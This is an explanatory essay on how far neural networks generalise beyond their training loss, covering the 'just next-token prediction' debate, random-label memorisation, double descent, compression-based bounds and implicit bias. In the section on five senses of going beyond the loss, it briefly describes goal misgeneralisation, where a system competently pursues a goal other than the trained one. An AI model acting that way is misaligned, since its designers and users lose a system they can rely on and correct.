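# Do deep learning systems generalise beyond loss minimisation?

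## What would it mean for a neural network to go beyond its training loss?

Deep learning makes computer programs, called artificial neural networks, from examples instead of hand-written rules. Nearly all current systems for text, images and speech use these networks. Engineers train a network only by lowering a single number, the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the answers they supplied. Yet people use trained networks on cases nobody supplied an answer for, in settings unlike those the data came from, and for tasks nobody had in mind during training. Researchers disagree about how far they can rely on such uses, partly because the phrase "beyond the loss" covers several different claims.

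### Networks, losses and test sets

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, for example by replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the result, and so on until the last layer gives the output. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Large networks have billions of weights, too many to set by hand.

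To train a network f, engineers need n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ that turns each output into a penalty. The average penalty over the examples is the empirical risk:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and how steeply. It adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process, often many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples.

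A low empirical risk is easy to get in a useless way. A program that stored the training examples in a table and looked them up would score a perfect zero and have nothing to offer on any other input. Engineers care more about the population risk, which is the expected penalty on a fresh example from the source P that produced the training examples:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) a random draw from P

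Engineers cannot compute the expected loss R(f) exactly, because that would require all the data the source could produce. They estimate it with the average loss on a test set, a group of examples set aside before training. The generalisation gap is R(f) − Rₙ(f), where Rₙ(f) is the average loss on the training examples.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the same scheme. Such a model reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Nobody has to write out answers, since the text itself shows which token did come next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out the standard loss, called cross-entropy, as a sum over every position k in every training text:

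L = −Σ log p(token k | tokens before k)

A position adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave the actual token a probability near 1, and a lot if that probability was near 0. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that how low the loss gets depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training.

### The loss as a stand-in, twice over

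A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is typically trained to minimise cross-entropy, but its makers want accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Gradient descent can't optimise accuracy directly because a tiny change in one weight almost never flips an answer, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Cross-entropy is used instead because it changes smoothly, but its changes don't always match changes in accuracy. For a photograph of a cat, a probability of 0.90 for "cat" gives a loss of 0.11 (with natural logarithms), 0.51 gives 0.67 and 0.49 gives 0.71. Moving from 0.90 to 0.51 raises the loss substantially but leaves the answer right, while moving from 0.51 to 0.49 barely changes the loss but makes the answer wrong.

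Accuracy is also only a stand-in for what the designers want. It is measured on photographs that somebody collected and labelled, but the designers want a program that works on photographs people will take next year, with other cameras and of breeds missing from the collection. The gap is wider for a language model. Its loss falls when it continues a text as the writer did, including any mistakes, but users want a true answer or a program that runs. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to do. The training objective is the loss, or any other quantity that training lowers or raises. A proxy objective is a training objective that tracks the intended goal in most training cases but is not identical to it.

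An objective of this sort is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people chose because it usually points towards what they want. The same literature also uses "heuristic" for rules of thumb that a network learns. For example, a network trained on school word problems might learn to add up the numbers whenever "altogether" appears in the question, which works on some inputs but not in general. So the complaint that deep learning is "only heuristic" may mean that the loss is a rough guide to the goal, or that the network is a collection of rough rules. Either can be true without the other, because a network could learn heuristics under a perfect objective if these were enough to bring the loss down, and it could find an exact rule for a badly chosen objective.

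### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose the training data consist of four points: 0 goes to 0, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 3 to 6. The rule 2x fits them exactly, and so does 2x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3), because the added product is zero whenever x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Both rules therefore have zero loss. At x = 4 the product is 4 · 3 · 2 · 1 = 24, so the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 32. They also differ between the training points. At x = 2.5, they give 5 and about 4.06. Multiplying the product by any constant keeps the loss at zero, so a rule that fits the data perfectly can give any number at x = 4.

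Most people would say 8 because they prefer the simpler rule, though neither the four points nor the loss requires that answer. A learning procedure also needs some preference. Whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias. The part of that bias that comes from the training procedure, without being written into the objective, is called implicit bias. If a network trained on these points answers 8, its low loss only partly explains why.

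A test set can distinguish the two rules only if its source produces inputs on which they differ. If the source only ever produces 0, 1, 2 and 3, both rules also have zero population risk, and no amount of fresh data from it will separate them. If it sometimes produces a 4, a modest test set will show the difference. A test score is evidence about the cases that the source covers, and rules with the same score can disagree wildly on all other inputs.

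### Five senses of "beyond the loss"

People who ask whether networks go beyond their loss may have any of five things in mind. They call for different evidence.

| Sense | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | Loss on held-out examples stays close to the training loss | Held-out loss is much higher, or the "new" examples turn out to sit in the training data |
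| Abilities that the loss value does not fix | Two models reach the same test loss, and one can do something the other cannot | Test loss alone predicts every ability, whichever model has it |
| Inputs from a changed source | Performance holds on data from another place, time or set of conditions | Performance drops although the task is the same |
| New kinds of task | With its weights unchanged, a model does a task outside its training tasks | Success vanishes once researchers exclude close look-alikes of the training data |
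| Goals other than the one trained on | In new situations the system competently pursues something else | In new situations it keeps to the trained goal, or simply becomes incompetent |

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the next. If the source stops at 3, the odd polynomial passes every test on new examples from that source but fails badly, by most people's standards, on a 4. Earlier theorists asked why training tends to find a network with low test loss among the many that minimise training loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that different language models can also share the minimum test loss and still behave very differently on prompts the training source never produces, a claim they support with small experiments on artificial languages.

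Going beyond the loss is good when it means behaving well on new inputs, but it can also mean skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it is worse than simply breaking down.

A single failure is weaker evidence against a capability than it seems. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will start to suspect that the student memorised the answers. Critics of language models reason the same way: a model with a certain capability would succeed on every type of task for which it suffices, so failure on one type should lower confidence that the model has it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this as an inference to the best explanation, which no longer holds if there is a better explanation for the failure.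 Their example is a model miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. A wrong count would then be better explained by the model's input than by an inability to count. Successes need the same scrutiny, since a right answer to a problem that was in the training data is very weak evidence of a capability.

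### Is a language model "just" a next-token predictor?

Arguments about the five senses are at their most heated over language models, whose training objective looks so modest. A common dismissal holds that these models are "just" next-token predictors and that anything grander is an illusion. In steps, it runs:

1. Training adjusts a language model's weights only to lower the next-token loss.
2. A system does only what its training selected it to do.
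3. So a language model only predicts next tokens.
4. Predicting next tokens takes no more than the surface statistics of text.
5. So a language model does not reason or apply general rules, whatever its output looks like.

The best-known deflationary statement comes from the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan. Asking a model who first walked on the Moon, Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, wrote, really amounts to asking which words are likely to follow that question in the vast public body of text. To the objection that a model which solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" prediction, he replied that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". (LLM is short for large language model.)

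That is step 3, which Shanahan infers from what the program does, taking in tokens and returning probabilities, rather than from premise 2. He also rejects the crude version of premise 4. A model that cut and pasted fragments of its training text could not solve unseen problems, he says, and he thinks it plausible that a large model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. He doubts that "belief" applies to the bare model because it cannot check its words against any outside reality. Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected the reductionist position that readers had attributed to him. He wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it, and he found talk of belief less and less misleading as engineers build the bare model into systems that see, use tools and act.

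*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defends a position closer to the full argument. It argues that a model's "reasoning" is a feature that the token-completion mechanism implements, and that successive GPT models gained nothing extraordinary except scale and broader data.

Premise 1 is a problem for that last claim. After the initial training on text, called pretraining, developers now add several further stages. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, list reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training raises a reward based on people's judgements of the answers, and reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. They point out that it is often simply false that a model was trained only to predict the next token, although pretraining still used by far the most data and computing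 when they wrote. The sceptic can concede this with little damage to the argument. Shanahan had already argued that human feedback still leaves a model of the distribution of human language, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. The sceptic can widen premise 1 to "lower a loss or raise a reward", and the argument then depends entirely on premise 2.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give two arguments against the conclusion that language models are just next-token predictors. The first is that a product's function can change when its makers rework it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers had added colours and moulds to suit children's play. WD-40 began as a water displacer and remains one, even though many people lubricate hinges with it, because nobody has reworked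 the formula for lubrication. The philosophers say language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers rework them to answer questions and give advice. But they admit that WD-40 lubricates hinges well. On their own account, what a thing is for is separate from what it can do, so an argument about a language model's function doesn't establish its abilities.

Their other argument, which is about explanation, is stronger. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't tell anyone how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that fact can't explain the difference between them. Explaining it requires describing what each network has learned about the relations among words. And if reduction to a lower level were always an improvement, there would be no reason to stop at tokens.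 We could describe a language model as "just" a number cruncher, which hardly anyone finds illuminating.

What gives premise 2 its pull, I think one can say without the first person, is an ambiguity in "predicts".

 

The word "predictor" can describe a system's inputs and outputs, or it can describe how the system computes one from the other. A pocket calculator that printed its results digit by digit would be a next-digit predictor in the first sense, but that description would leave out the arithmetic. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, note that several accounts of language models start by distinguishing the trained model from the training process, whose objective the model need not share.

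### The comparison with evolution

Human evolution is the standard counterexample to premise 2. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and Hussain and colleagues joke that the premise would therefore make human beings "just next-child producers". Selection preserved traits that went along with more offspring in past conditions, such as a taste for rich food, a desire for sex and an ability to learn. People act on those traits without computing their expected number of descendants, and when conditions change the traits can work against reproduction, as they do when people use contraception.

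Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) draws on an older idea that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. His example is a monk who swears celibacy even though natural selection shaped his brain for reproduction. In this analogy, reproductive success corresponds to the loss, genes to the weights, and the ancestral environment to the training data.

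The match is inexact in several places. Alexander concedes that his essay mixes up two levels. Evolution designed a creature that learns, much as a company designs a training set-up. Next-token training is closer to learning within one lifetime. According to the theory of predictive coding, that learning works by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the errors. If the theory is right, premises 2 and 4 would count against human thought as well as the machines. But it is still a theory, and Kulveit and colleagues, who apply a related one to language models, stress that animals constantly perceive the effects of their own actions, while language models mostly do not.

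Hussain and colleagues add that the ancestral environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have pushed animals towards aims that favour thinking. They answer that people with aims wrote most of the training text, so a model that captured those aims would predict the text better.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* makes a more technical objection to the analogy, which Eliezer Yudkowsky uses to argue that advanced AI will acquire dangerous values of its own. Genes and the structures they build act repeatedly during a lifetime, so a single mutation can set up a repeating process of trial and correction. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes its input through each layer once to produce a token, so it would have to build each round of such a loop separately. The essay's author dropped this thesis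 after finding a paper that seemed to refute it, then returned to it because the paper's networks were so simplified. The objection also does not account for a language model reading its own earlier output before producing each new token, which allows a loop to run through the text.

These differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the history of life to predict which goals or abilities a network will acquire. They matter much less for premise 2, which is a universal claim, so one exception is enough to refute it.

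### What prediction demands

Predicting the last line of a worked proof, or the output of a program printed above it, can be as hard as working out the answer, yet Premise 4 treats prediction as an easy task. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising next-token loss leads to models for which a test with limited computing power cannot tell k-token stretches of output from the training text. This is evidence that a loss defined on single tokens can also constrain longer sequences. The proof concerns recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary from token to token, so it does not automatically apply to transformers.

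The training objective still affects how a language model behaves. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, attributes many weaknesses of language models to next-token prediction, including the build-up of errors over a long answer. One difficulty is that the most likely next token may not begin the most likely whole sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has probability 0.4. If ten equally likely endings follow A, each complete sequence through A has probability 0.06. If one ending follows B with probability 0.9, that sequence has probability 0.36, but a program that always picks the most likely next token will choose A and never produce it.

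The first misconception in Lin's (2026) *Six misconceptions about large language models* is that they are "just next-token predictors". Current models do predict tokens, he argues, but the training objective does not fully describe the system that people use. His evidence is GeneGPT, a language model with access to online genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is a good reason to judge whole systems, but it is weaker evidence about what the network learned in training, since much of the gain must come from the databases.

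Both sceptics and enthusiasts tend to draw too much from the slogan that language models are "just autocomplete". *Against LLM reductionism* objects that the slogan includes further claims that need separate evidence, for instance that models only memorise and cannot handle data unlike their training data. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, name the "Just an X" fallacy, which starts from low-level computational details, and defend the view that sophisticated language models are full agents with beliefs and intentions. But refuting a bad argument against that view does not give a reason to accept it. Knowing how a model was trained does not settle whether it learned a general rule or a patchwork that happens to predict well. To find out, researchers have to test it on inputs where the two would give different answers, or examine its internals.

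## Why do networks that could memorise their training data predict new cases?

Neural networks are good at predicting new examples from the same source as their training data, which is the least demanding way to go beyond the training loss. Theory gave little reason to expect them to succeed. Many of these networks have more weights than training examples, enough to memorise every answer, and statistics textbooks warned that a model with no training error would typically predict poorly.

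### Photographs with random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how well ordinary networks could memorise their training data in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They left the networks and training settings unchanged. The images no longer carried any information about the labels, so a network could get the training answers right only by memorising them.

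| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

All three networks learned the random labels perfectly or nearly so, and training took only modestly longer than with the true labels. They classified about 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

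The usual precautions against memorising explain little of why networks predict new cases. Inception already reached 85.75% test accuracy on true labels without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of its training images. Adding both raised this to 89.05%. Weight decay also didn't stop Inception from memorising random labels, although AlexNet failed to learn them when weight decay was on.

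Why was this such a problem for theory? Let H be the set of all functions that a network design can compute with some setting of its weights. The classical strategy is to show that, with enough examples, the empirical risk of every function in H lies close to its population risk. It then doesn't matter which function training picks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that such a guarantee gets weaker as the capacity of H grows, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, for two-class problems, is called Rademacher complexity:

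Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1, and the sum measures how well the function h agrees with those labels. If, for every possible labelling, H contains a function that fits it, the complexity is 1, the largest possible value. Zhang and colleagues had tested almost exactly this condition. With a complexity near 1, the bound allows a test error of 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it holds for any network.

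Inception has the same H and the same number of training examples whether its labels are true or random, yet it classifies 86% of new images correctly after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones. A bound that depends only on H and n has to cover both cases, so however carefully it is calculated, it can't guarantee more than 10% accuracy. An explanation has to involve the particular function that training finds, and therefore the data.

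The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor explanation of how well a network predicts new cases. The plain network has slightly more weights than Inception and also fits the true labels perfectly, but it classifies barely half of the new images correctly.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the textbook picture, test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, discusses double descent, in which the error falls, rises, and falls again as the model grows. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example.

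A linear model with one training example shows both the peak and the second fall. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and each feature equals the answer plus independent random noise of variance 1. With one feature, only one weight fits the training example. If noise makes that feature 0.1, the weight must be 10, and a new case with the same answer and a feature of 1.2 gets a prediction of 12. With a hundred features, infinitely many weight settings fit. The one with the smallest sum of squares spreads the weight over all hundred features, so most of the noise cancels. Its prediction for the new case is about 0.5, which is too low but much closer than 12. With ten training examples instead of one, the prediction is about 0.9.

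The extra parameters help by allowing a choice among many perfect fits, provided the choice is sensible. Wilson reproduced double descent in a linear model and in an 18-layer image network. He notes that physicists had described the effect by 1989.

Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. For example, a training set might have 1,000 inputs spread between 0 and 1, ten of them with wrong answers. Suppose a rule follows the true curve except within 0.0001 of each wrong example, where it gives that example's wrong answer. The rule fits all 1,000 examples, including the wrong ones, but if new inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is wrong on at most 0.2% of them.

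In real networks, the damage from wrong labels is less contained. When Zhang and colleagues randomised varying shares of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the share randomised, up to the 90% expected from random guessing. Networks trained with some wrong labels still kept much of their accuracy.

Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely, for a model that can fit pure noise but predicts well when the data have structure. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power. If the penalty doubles with every power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 1,024 times as much as an equal constant term. Given points on a straight line, this model returns the line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Given random points, it uses the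 higher powers to fit them too. Polynomials are well understood, and this one can do both of the things that made neural networks look paradoxical.

### A bound that depends on the function found

The polynomial suggests a different sort of guarantee, one that charges for the function training found and ignores all those it could have found. The countable-hypothesis bound works in this way. Before seeing any data, somebody gives each possible function h a prior probability P(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every h satisfies

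R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + Δ · √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2n) )

R(h) is the population risk, Rₙ(h) the empirical risk, Δ the range of the loss, and the logarithms are natural.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality. For a single function h fixed in advance, the chance that its empirical risk falls short of its population risk by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). Setting this bound equal to δ · P(h) for each function and solving for ε gives the square-root term. The chance that at least one function's shortfall reaches its own ε is then at most the sum of all the δ · P(h), which is at most δ.

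A common choice is P(h) = 2^−K, where K is the number of bits in the shortest file from which a program could rebuild the function. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 (so Δ = 1), n is 100,000 and δ is 0.05. For K = 1,000, log 1/P(h) is about 693 and log 1/δ about 3, so the extra term is √(696/200,000), or about 0.06. With at least 95% probability over the choice of training sample, a function with 2% error on the training data then has at most 8% error on fresh data. For K = 1,000,000, the extra term is 1.86. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The extra term reaches 1 when K is roughly 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes.

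That is far less than the roughly 53 million bits the small Inception network would need at 32 bits per weight. Researchers therefore have to compress a trained network drastically before the formula gives a useful bound. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who did this and proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

This bound can also differ between true and random labels. With ten classes, each random label carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information, so 100,000 of them carry about 332,000 bits. Except by extreme luck, a network that reproduces them all can't fit into a much smaller file. The extra term is then 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be. True labels depend on the images in regular ways, so a shorter file may be enough to reproduce them.

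PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, apply to a probability distribution Q over functions. They replace log 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q is from the prior P. This term can be many bits smaller when many weight settings do equally well, because there is no need to specify exactly which one to use.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds for large language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. It did so by compressing the difference between a model's random starting weights and its trained weights. The bounds improved as the models grew. The paper presents this as disproving the claim that larger models are just better at regurgitating their training data. That conclusion goes too far, because a model can have a small average gap between its loss on training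 data and on new text, and still recite particular training passages word for word.

These early bounds counted each document as one example, which kept n small. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that they held only for compressed versions of GPT-2, an early language model, whose output was ungrammatical. The paper counts tokens instead, which makes n far larger, and reaches non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. But being non-vacuous is a weak requirement, and the bounds concern how well a compressed model predicts text, so they don't show that its answers are true.

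Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that newer explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good prediction. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training found, such as its small weights or short description, and the three philosophers argue that no theorem connects those properties to good prediction.

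The countable-hypothesis bound is only an apparent counterexample. It applies to single functions, but it holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data. It would give an equally strong guarantee to a very complicated function that had been assigned a high prior probability and then fitted the data. Short descriptions get good guarantees because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a large sample by luck. The theorem doesn't explain why a short description should fit photographs or English text, which is a fact about the world, so the complaint has force on that point.

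### Gradient descent or the map from weights to functions?

Something must also steer training towards functions with short descriptions, since the loss doesn't. One camp credits gradient descent.

A linear model with two weights can fit a single training example in many ways. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the answer is 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights, so training that starts from (0, 0) can only end at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squares, or minimum norm, although the loss does not penalise large weights. If training starts from (4, −2), the same procedure ends at (5, 0), so the implicit bias depends on both the procedure and the starting point.

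Deep networks are much harder to analyse. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that rigorous results mostly cover simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks. They try to measure the bias instead. If training stops early, the loss still has a slope at the final weights. They assume that a hidden penalty exactly balances that slope and solve for the penalty's strength. In a case where the answer is known from theory, their method recovers the quadratic weight penalty that early stopping should produce. They also estimate the hidden penalty from dropout, which disables random units during training.

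Another popular explanation is that gradient descent finds flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely raise the loss. These weights can be stored with less precision, so they fit into a smaller file and give a better bound on the error on new cases. But the same function can be represented by different weights, and flatness depends on which ones are used. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, an engineer can change the flatness without changing any output by multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10. Wilson acknowledges this problem but still thinks the link between flatness and prediction is real.

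According to the rival explanation, the map from weights to functions favours simple functions before training begins. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The team drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Functions with short descriptions appeared far more often, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of its description.

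They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check whether the preference for simplicity was responsible, they weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. These networks also fitted the training inputs perfectly, but were much worse at predicting simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets.

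Even the weakened networks gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This preference was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit needed to describe them. The complicated functions are therefore more probable in total unless the preference for simple ones is strong enough to offset that growth.

If the map from weights to functions explains most of this generalisation, networks trained without gradient descent should predict about as well. The crudest alternative is Guess & Check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe conflicting experiments on this method. Chiang and colleagues found that it predicted about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in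 that experiment and found that Guess & Check predicted worse, most clearly in wide networks.

Alexander and colleagues also studied a problem where they could prove results. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, given that its rows are all blends of a few patterns, and the "network" is a product of matrices. They proved that widening this network makes Guess & Check worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. For linear networks with suitably rescaled random weights, they proved that deepening improves Guess & Check, with predictions becoming perfect in the limit. Roughly and intuitively, a product of very wide random matrices looks like a table of independent random numbers, whereas a long product is dominated by a single pattern. In their experiments, gradient descent predicted well at every width and depth. Good prediction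 therefore provably depends on gradient descent in some networks but not in others.

A newer theorem supports the map camp for more realistic networks. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider choosing the weights of a network with W units in each of D layers uniformly at random from all settings that fit the n training examples. They assume that a much smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, could also explain the data. The chance that the randomly chosen network gets a new example wrong is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and the input and output dimensions.

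The reason is that the large network can reproduce the small one with an enormous number of different weight settings. Only the weights that feed into w units in each layer, roughly wWD in all, have to stay close to particular values. Most of the large network's weights, which number about W²D, can take almost any value. Good solutions still fill only a tiny share of the space of weights, but that share is far larger than it would be if every weight had to be close to the right value. A function that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the share filled by bad solutions that still fit the data shrinks quickly as n grows. With enough examples, it becomes much smaller than the share filled by good solutions. The volume of good settings plays much the same role here as the prior P(h) in the bound above.

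For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the large network has about 9 million weights, but wdWD is only 300,000. Ignoring constants, the theorem therefore gives a meaningful bound at a few hundred thousand examples, which is far fewer than a bound based on counting weights would need but still more than CIFAR-10 contains. The theorem also covers wrong labels, but the guarantee is weaker. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order Wε, which for this network exceeds 1 once more than one label in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang call the procedure the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and nobody can run it in practice. The theorem shows that good prediction doesn't always require a clever optimiser, but it doesn't show that actual optimisers leave the built-in preference unchanged.

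In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With basic gradient descent and a low learning rate (small steps), test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though every network classified over 99.5% of the training images correctly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data did not close the gap. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap fell to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of ordinary gradient descent eliminated it and reached 94.2% accuracy.

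That last result counts against the view that random starting weights explain the success of practical networks, because the best training recipe also erased the influence of those weights. But the team varied only the scale of the starting weights and kept the network design fixed. The design could still create a preference for simplicity, and the result fits the view that training filters such a preference instead of supplying all of it.

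### The signal channel and the reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, a preprint from May 2026, look for the answer in what happens over the whole course of training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Changing the weights to correct one training output also moves other outputs. A table called the neural tangent kernel records how strongly each pair of outputs moves together.
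2. Some combinations of outputs are easy to move in this way and others hardly move at all. Litman and Guo add up the effect over training. The combinations along which training reduced the loss form the "signal channel", and those along which it did nothing form the "reservoir".
3. Predictions on new inputs change only through the same changes in the weights. Any error left in the reservoir therefore has no effect on them.
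4. Inside the signal channel, real patterns push the weights in a consistent direction from one batch of examples to the next, so their effect grows in proportion to training time. Accidents of individual batches push in random directions and partly cancel, so their effect grows only like the square root of training time.

On this account, overfitting is benign when the noise sits in the reservoir, and double descent occurs because noise moves between the reservoir and the signal channel as the model grows. Litman and Guo claim that the theory also covers grokking, in which a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data. Earlier kernel theories mostly assumed that the table in step 1 stays nearly fixed. In one of Litman and Guo's experiments, the table changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and their formula still predicted changes in test outputs from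 changes in training outputs with a correlation of 0.991.

Step 3 follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is secure but limited in what it can explain. The reservoir contains only error that training never removed. A network that has fitted every random label exactly, as Inception did, has no such error left, so its memorised noise can't be in the reservoir. The explanation for that kind of noise therefore depends on step 4, which needs further assumptions about how stable training is. The proposal is recent, and its claim to unify so many phenomena needs independent testing.

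### How much of this is peculiar to deep learning?

According to Wilson, very little of this behaviour is unique to neural networks. Linear models also show double descent, and polynomials with the right penalty can fit noise and still predict new cases well. Generalisation bounds compatible with both have existed for decades. He argues that these cases share a "soft inductive bias", meaning that a flexible model rules nothing out but prefers some solutions to others. He does think networks are distinctive in other ways, such as learning their own features and working across so many kinds of data.

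Wilson's examples undermine the idea that good prediction after a perfect fit is a paradox unique to neural networks, but they explain less about why neural networks predict well. Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for simplicity into the penalty by hand, whereas nobody did this for a deep network. The bound uses the network's file size, which is measured after training. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks often compress better than smaller ones.

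Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, is emerging, though they admit that present understanding "remains primitive". As evidence they cite simplified networks that can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and regularities that recur across very different systems. They prefer accurate predictions of what typically happens to guarantees about the worst case. This would avoid the problem with vacuous bounds, which are true but too loose to be useful for prediction.

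Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead describes the field as a family of partly overlapping research programmes, each with its own assumptions. This fits the current evidence better, because the results come from different settings. The proof that networks can need gradient descent concerns products of matrices, "deep lifts" concerns a procedure nobody can run, and the clearest measurements of simplicity come from functions with seven inputs. A single theory may yet connect these results, but for now that is a prediction by Simon and colleagues.

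### The assumption about the source

Every guarantee above assumes that the training and test data come from the same source. The countable-hypothesis bound relies on this assumption when it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the training examples to be independent draws from the distribution that defines the population risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but say it is not in dispute in the puzzle about memorising networks.

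The proof that a network has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 therefore covers new photographs collected and labelled in the same way as the training photographs. It gives no limit on the error rate for pictures from another camera or decade, however short the network's description is. Theorists can extend such bounds to data from a different source only by adding assumptions about how the two sources are related.

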